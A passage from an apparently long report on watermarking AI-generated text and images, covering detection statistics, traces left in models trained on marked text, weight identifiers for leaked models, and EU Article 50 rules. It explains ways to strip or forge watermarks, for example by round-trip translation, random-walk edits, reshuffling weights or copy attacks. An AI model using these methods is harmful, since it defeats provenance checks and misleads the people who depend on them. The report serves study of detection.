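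The method works because small advantages add up. The detector uses the key, the token and its context to give each token a random score from a bell curve. The best of ten drafts of a chunk scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above an ordinary chunk. Over 16 chunks, the advantage for the whole text grows to $1.54 \times \sqrt{16} \approx 6.2$ standard deviations, while a false-positive rate of one in a million requires only 4.75.

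Giboulot and Furon tested these settings on 296 news articles, book summaries and stories of up to 256 tokens, written by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The detector recognized nearly all of the watermarked texts, however much randomness the model used, and the texts lost almost no quality. Aaronson's method did as well only at high randomness settings, which people seldom use. WaterMax also resisted partial edits better than the others at low randomness, but translating a text into another language and back defeated every method.

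Its margin is not large, though. By the paper's formula, the detection rate falls to one half once edits spoil about 23% of the token scores. Each score depends on six tokens, so changing one token in every 26 could be enough if the changes are well spaced.

Generating the 296 texts with WaterMax took about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 6 minutes for the other methods. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) dismiss WaterMax as "impractical for production". TextSeal, Meta's text watermark, builds on Aaronson's method and adds at most 0.3% to the generation time. It switches at random between two keys, because with a single key Aaronson's method gives the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt. WaterMax may be more practical for rewriting existing documents, where nobody is waiting for a reply, and the 2025 rephrasing study included it for that purpose.

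### Traces in models trained on marked text

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. That model's owner may have forbidden this. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a watermark meant for detecting AI text also leaves a statistical trace in a model trained on that text. They called this radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images.

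In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat with 7 billion parameters generated 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, using a green-list watermark with a two-token context. Sander and his coauthors, who included Furon, then fine-tuned the suspect model, the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text was watermarked.

The ordinary detector works poorly on the suspect's output. The green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the suspect has learned a slight preference for green tokens only after contexts in its training data, and the test has to concentrate on those. If the suspect's weights are open, the investigator feeds watermarked text through it and scores its most likely next token at each position. If the suspect is available only through an online service, the investigator prompts it with watermarked instructions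 and scores only the tokens in its answers that follow contexts common in the original model's watermarked text.

The result also depends on whether the owner kept the texts used in training. If not, the investigator has to generate new watermarked text of the same kind and hope that many of its contexts also appear in the training data. The table shows how little watermarked training text was enough in each case and the p-value obtained.

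| Access to the suspect model | Owner has the training texts | Owner does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1% marked: below $10^{-30}$ | 5% marked: below $10^{-5}$ |
| Answers only | 1% marked: below $10^{-10}$ | 10% marked: about $10^{-5}$ |

The bottom right case is the most realistic for a commercial chatbot, and it took about 1.5 million generated tokens, or roughly 10,000 queries. Membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, doesn't need a watermark, but it worked only with open weights and known training texts.

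Repetition is an even bigger problem here than in ordinary detection because the prompts are watermarked, and a model that copies phrases from them will seem biased toward green tokens. Without a correction, the average p-value for an innocent model with closed weights was below $10^{-30}$. Sander and colleagues excluded contexts that had already appeared in the prompt, as well as repeated combinations of context and token. The average then rose to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

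Someone who wants to hide that a model was trained on watermarked text can weaken the trace by fine-tuning the model again on human-written text. With 10% of the original training data watermarked, this raised the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. The owner's choice of context length for the watermark matters more. In a test with closed weights and fully watermarked training data, the average p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with a one-token context, $10^{-10}$ with two tokens and only 0.04 with four. Longer contexts recur less often, so the suspect model has fewer chances to learn each preference.

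A low p-value also isn't evidence of intent, because crowd workers may paste chatbot answers into the data they are paid to write, and the company that trains on that data may not know.

*TextSeal* extended the test to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's worked solutions. A 3-billion-parameter student learned from the mathematical reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The student inherited the watermark whether the teacher used Aaronson's method, TextSeal or SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models. TextSeal's best p-value was about $10^{-110}$, but this was an easy case because the weights were open, the training texts were known and the training data contained only watermarked solutions.

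*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies the idea to benchmark questions. The publisher watermarks the questions, then runs them through a suspect model to check whether it was trained on them, which would make its score meaningless. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) adapts the test to models that several parties train together. It compares the suspect model with models that were not trained on the marked text. This requires having such models but avoids relying on a formula.

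### Identifying the model itself

Radioactivity reveals where a model's training text came from. A company that shares a model's weights with its customers may also want to know which customer leaked a copy. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes how to give each customer a model with different weights but the same behaviour. This is possible because transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a great deal of redundancy.

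For example, a layer adds up the contributions of thousands of artificial neurons, and their order does not affect the sum, so the developer can shuffle the neurons as long as the weights leading into and out of each one move together. The developer can also multiply certain weights by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. A third method transforms two matrices in the attention mechanism so that the changes cancel when the model multiplies the matrices.

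To store an identifier, the developer prepares 256 random shuffles for each block of the network and applies one of them, which encodes one byte. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 64 blocks, so it holds 64 bytes. To read the identifier from a leaked copy, the developer tries each of the 256 shuffles on the original weights of each block and picks the one whose result is closest to the leaked block. This requires no training, and marking a 70-billion-parameter model took less than two minutes per method without a GPU.

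After added noise, rounding of the weights to 3 bits or deletion of half of them, a full comparison still recovered more than 99% of the identifiers' bytes. A faster version that compared only 100 rows of each matrix recovered as few as 51%, but matching half of a 64-byte identifier is more than enough, with a p-value below $10^{-60}$. Fine-tuning did no damage to the identifiers in the one model on which Fernandez and colleagues tested it. The model's behaviour changed slightly because computers round the weights. Each method changed about 0.2% of the predicted tokens, and all three together changed 1.8%.

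However, a customer who knows the method can shuffle the neurons again without hurting the model's performance. The developer could still show that the model is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it. Combining the three methods makes erasure harder, since the customer must undo all of them. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem by basing the watermark on a product of attention matrices that is meant to stay the same when someone rearranges the weights.

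Reading an identifier in the weights also requires access to them, which a thief who runs the model behind an online service will not give. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) recognise a classifier from its answers to ordinary images, without any watermark. A compressed or slightly retrained copy tends to repeat the original's mistakes, whereas a different classifier with similar accuracy tends to make mistakes on other images. The experiments covered more than 1,000 versions of 35 image classifiers.

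If the hidden model was one of these known versions, at most three well-chosen images were enough to confirm or reject a suspicion, except for rare pairs of versions that gave identical answers. For unknown versions, Maho and colleagues measure how strongly the hidden model's answers depend statistically on the suspected original's. The investigator can set the threshold to keep false positives below a chosen rate, but no formula gives an upper limit on how many altered copies the test will miss. Such queries also could not identify the customer who leaked a model, because copies that differ only in their shuffled weights give practically the same answers.

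## How far watermark detection can be trusted

In *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, a 2024 position paper, Fernandez, Level and Furon say they think researchers have worried too much about robustness, which they call "not truly problematic". They would rather see work on how people should use and trust a detection, and on how companies can make their systems work together. They also consider watermarking inevitable because of its advantages over forensics and fingerprinting, two other ways of tracing content. Forensics looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as regular patterns in an image's frequencies. Fingerprinting stores a compact description of known content and compares new content with it.

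In his thesis, Fernandez reports that watermarking detected as many generated images as a forensic method did on cropped, resized and compressed images, with a false-positive rate ten million times lower. He also reports that, after a crop to half size, images the platform had altered in advance were about eight times as easy to find as images it had only fingerprinted. These advantages apply only to content that someone chose to mark. A forensic detector may still recognise the output of a generator whose developer did nothing to mark it.

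### Casual users

In his slides *What is in the black box?*, Furon asks "Who are we fighting?" and gives two answers. Watermarking and forensics both work against the first, "Joe Sixpack" (American slang for an ordinary person), who uses a commercial product. He marks both methods as failures against the second, a mafia or a hostile state that can train its own generator. He also lists open-source generators, with only a question mark.

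Fernandez makes the same distinction in his thesis. He aims to deter 99% of the population by making watermark removal hard enough that nobody does it by accident, and perhaps illegal too. Hollywood's motto for film copy protection in the 2000s was "keep honest people honest", and removing that protection also became illegal.

So the claim about robustness covers casual users, and a watermark that only has to stop them needs to survive whatever they normally do to content, which can be a lot. According to *On-Device Watermarking* (2025), many people who work with image generators go through several rounds and polish the results in photo-editing software. Most of the image watermarks described above survive a fair amount of this.

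Watermark detection is less reliable for text than for images. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports a small test of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, on answers to five prompts. GPT-4o paraphrased and summarised each answer, which often pushed the score below the detection threshold. The test covered only fifteen texts, and the threshold came from a research toolkit, not from Google. But the result fits the WaterMax experiments, in which translating a text into another language and back defeated every method. Someone who asks a second chatbot to shorten an essay may remove a watermark without knowing it was there. "Not truly problematic" seems fair for images, but I would not extend it to text, or to speech that passes through a neural codec.

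### Determined attackers

In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe a proof that strong watermarking is impossible under assumptions they consider natural. To remove a watermark, an attacker needs a way to make small random changes, such as rewriting one sentence, and a way to judge whether the result is still as good, but doesn't need the key or the detector.

The attack is a random walk in which the attacker repeatedly makes a small change to the marked text and keeps the change if the quality holds up. If small changes can lead from any good answer to any other, the text eventually becomes a nearly random choice among all good answers to the prompt. A detector with a low false-positive rate flags very few good answers written without the key, so it will almost certainly miss the altered text. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the detector would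 then flag unmarked texts as well.

Edelman and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, and removed them all with little loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become more realistic as AI improves, since better models are also better judges.

Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found them doubtful. After hundreds of edits, every text still carried traces of the original, so the walk did not come close to picking a text at random. The automated judges were right only 77% of the time, and their mistakes added up over a long attack. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and this rate fell to 10% after human reviewers checked the quality.

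This is good evidence that the random walk is a poor attack in practice, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. An attacker only needs a good answer that scores below the threshold, not a random good answer, and translation may produce such an answer in two steps. The judges in that study were also weaker than today's models.

Danilo Francati, who worked on the impossibility proof, and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact limit in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. They treat a watermark as a string of coded symbols and calculate how many of them an attacker can change before detection becomes impossible. For bits, the limit is half. If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin toss, about half of them change and the result is pure noise. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag other noise too. For an alphabet of $q$ symbols, the limit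 is

$$1 - \frac{1}{q},$$

or 75% with four symbols. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that come close to this limit, so in principle a watermark can survive a great deal of damage.

However, the limit applies to the coded symbols, not the pixels, and a small edit can change many symbols at once. Francati and colleagues show this with a watermark hidden in the noise from which an image generator starts. Ordinary cropping and resizing flipped about half of the hidden signs and erased the watermark, while the picture still looked fine. Stable Signature, which was trained on crops, did much better on them, so the problem lies in the design Francati and colleagues tested, not in watermarking in general.

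In practice, few determined attackers will need any of this, because they can fine-tune the watermark out of an open model, as Hu and colleagues did with Stable Signature, or use a generator that never had one.

### What a detection proves

A platform that checks a billion unmarked images at a false-positive rate of one in a million will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. How far a flag can be trusted then depends on how many marked images the platform checks alongside them. The table assumes that the detector finds 90% of the marked images.

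| Marked images among the billion unmarked ones | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

For a popular generator, nearly every flag is correct, but 1,000 people still have their pictures flagged by mistake. For a small company with only 1,000 images in circulation, only about half the flags are correct. The errors also add up across companies. A platform that ran 100 companies' detectors on every image, each with a false positive rate of one in a million, would get about 100,000 false flags.

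Trusting a detection assumes that the stated false-positive rate is right, which for text required the corrections in *Three Bricks*, and that nobody has forged the watermark. A low p-value is evidence that the watermark signal did not arise by chance, but someone could still have forged it. If 1% of the genuine photographs in a certain kind of dispute carry a forged watermark, at least 1% of the genuine photographs there will be flagged, however strict the threshold.

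Furon points out in his slides that billions of items will carry a watermark made with the same technique. An attacker who breaks that technique can remove the mark to pass off a fake as real, or add it to make a real picture look fake. For example, a politician caught on camera could add the mark to the footage and claim it was fake.

Fernandez wrote in January 2025 that forging a watermark is considerably difficult without access to the internals of the embedder or extractor. But he had co-written a 2024 paper with Furon and others on a copy attack against their 2021 image watermark. A copy attack transfers the watermark from a marked image to another one. It may be even easier to upload a genuine photograph to a service that watermarks its output and ask for a tiny edit. The returned picture would carry a valid watermark but still be essentially true.

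### Who runs the detector

Making detectors public helps people check content, but it also helps attackers, even those who can only query them, as in BOWS-2. Fernandez knew of no case where anyone but a generator's owner had detected its watermark. He objected that this makes the company "both judge and jury". He preferred that trusted, unbiased bodies run detection, but did not say who they should be.

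Cryptography might offer a solution. One option is an asymmetric watermark like the one Furon proposed for DVDs, whose detector could be public. Another is a zero-knowledge protocol, in which the owner proves that a watermark is present without revealing anything that would help to remove it. Fernandez considers the existing versions impractical for wide use because they require too much computation.

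### When there is no watermark

A missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image isn't AI-generated. The generator may not add one, editing may have destroyed it, or the person checking may have used the wrong company's detector. Suppose half of the images in a collection are AI-generated, 30% of those come from generators that add a watermark, and 90% of the watermarks survive. The detector will flag 27% of the AI images. Of the images it doesn't flag, 42% will be AI-generated, compared with 50% before the test.

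Labels based on watermarks could therefore backfire. Fernandez worries that people will trust unlabeled content too much, including fakes from unknown models and real pictures used out of context. He sees more promise in combining evidence from many posts by the same account, since a watermark too weak to detect in one paraphrased text may be detectable in a longer sample.

### The European rules

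Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

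Furon's team seems to have had some part in this work. A December 2025 slide by Donikian lists the EU transparency working group on Article 50 under the team's research on watermarks for generated content, but does not give the team's role. Furon was not chair or vice-chair of the group on marking and detection. The published code names Kalina Bontcheva as chair and Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs.

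For most images, audio and video, the code requires both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. According to the code, the watermark may be less reliable near that length than in very long texts.

The code is more demanding on robustness than the position paper. Under the code, detection should survive typical processing such as screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. No text watermark described in this report reliably survives such round-trip translation, so what companies must achieve for text depends largely on how regulators interpret "technically feasible". Companies also have to assess deliberate attacks, including copying a watermark onto other content.

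The code does less to make detection results trustworthy. Companies have to measure their error rates and show that they are low, but the reliability measure sets no maximum error rate. When presenting a result, companies must say whether it comes from metadata or a watermark, but they don't have to give a p-value.

Companies must offer the detector for free, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. Small providers can charge heavy users. For plain text, however, companies may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, because the results can mislead. A university could then test a student's essay while the student could not. Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of a result, which would make it harder to misquote.

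This partly provides Fernandez's independent judge, because outsiders can run the test. But the company will often still operate the detector, and can offer it only as an online service.

### Claude, ChatGPT and SynthID

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026), including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the start-up Label4.ai. Midjourney and Stability AI, two well-known makers of image generators, are not on the list, although the law also applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

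Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models launched in the EU since the law took effect. It says the watermark is imperceptible and may survive copying, pasting and some editing. Policy Circle's *AI watermarks erase human authors twice, while claiming to protect authenticity*, a critical article, reports that users can't switch the watermark off on any Claude plan, free or paid. Anthropic itself says that a detected mark is not conclusive evidence that Claude produced the text, and that a missing one doesn't rule out AI.

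These limits are sensible, and they mean that a detection shows fairly little. Policy Circle objects that a detector can't distinguish a complete first draft by Claude from a human essay in which Claude corrected a comma. That is slightly overstated, because a single comma gives a statistical detector almost nothing to find. But if someone asks Claude to correct an essay and it writes out the whole text again, the detector may well flag the result, even though the ideas and most of the wording are human. A teacher therefore can't tell from a watermark who did the thinking.

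OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU in October 2026. When several chatbots watermark their text, someone checking a text of unknown origin has to know which company's detector to use. Fernandez, Level and Furon raised this interoperability problem in 2024. Fernandez gave the example of Suno, a music generator that watermarks its songs although no platform was checking for the marks.

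One solution is for companies to share a watermark. Nvidia, for example, began using Google's SynthID in 2025 for videos made with its Cosmos models. This avoids the need for a second detector, but a detection no longer identifies the company unless the watermark also carries a message identifying it. Sharing a watermark also gives attackers more reason to break it, because doing so would compromise the output of several companies.

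The European Commission's code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable. They can adopt a common way of querying one another's detectors, build a shared detection service, add a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or propose something comparable. A signpost would avoid running 100 detectors on every image and prevent most of the false flags that this would cause. But because the public can read the signpost, an attacker can also find and remove it more easily, and the checker would then have to try every detector.
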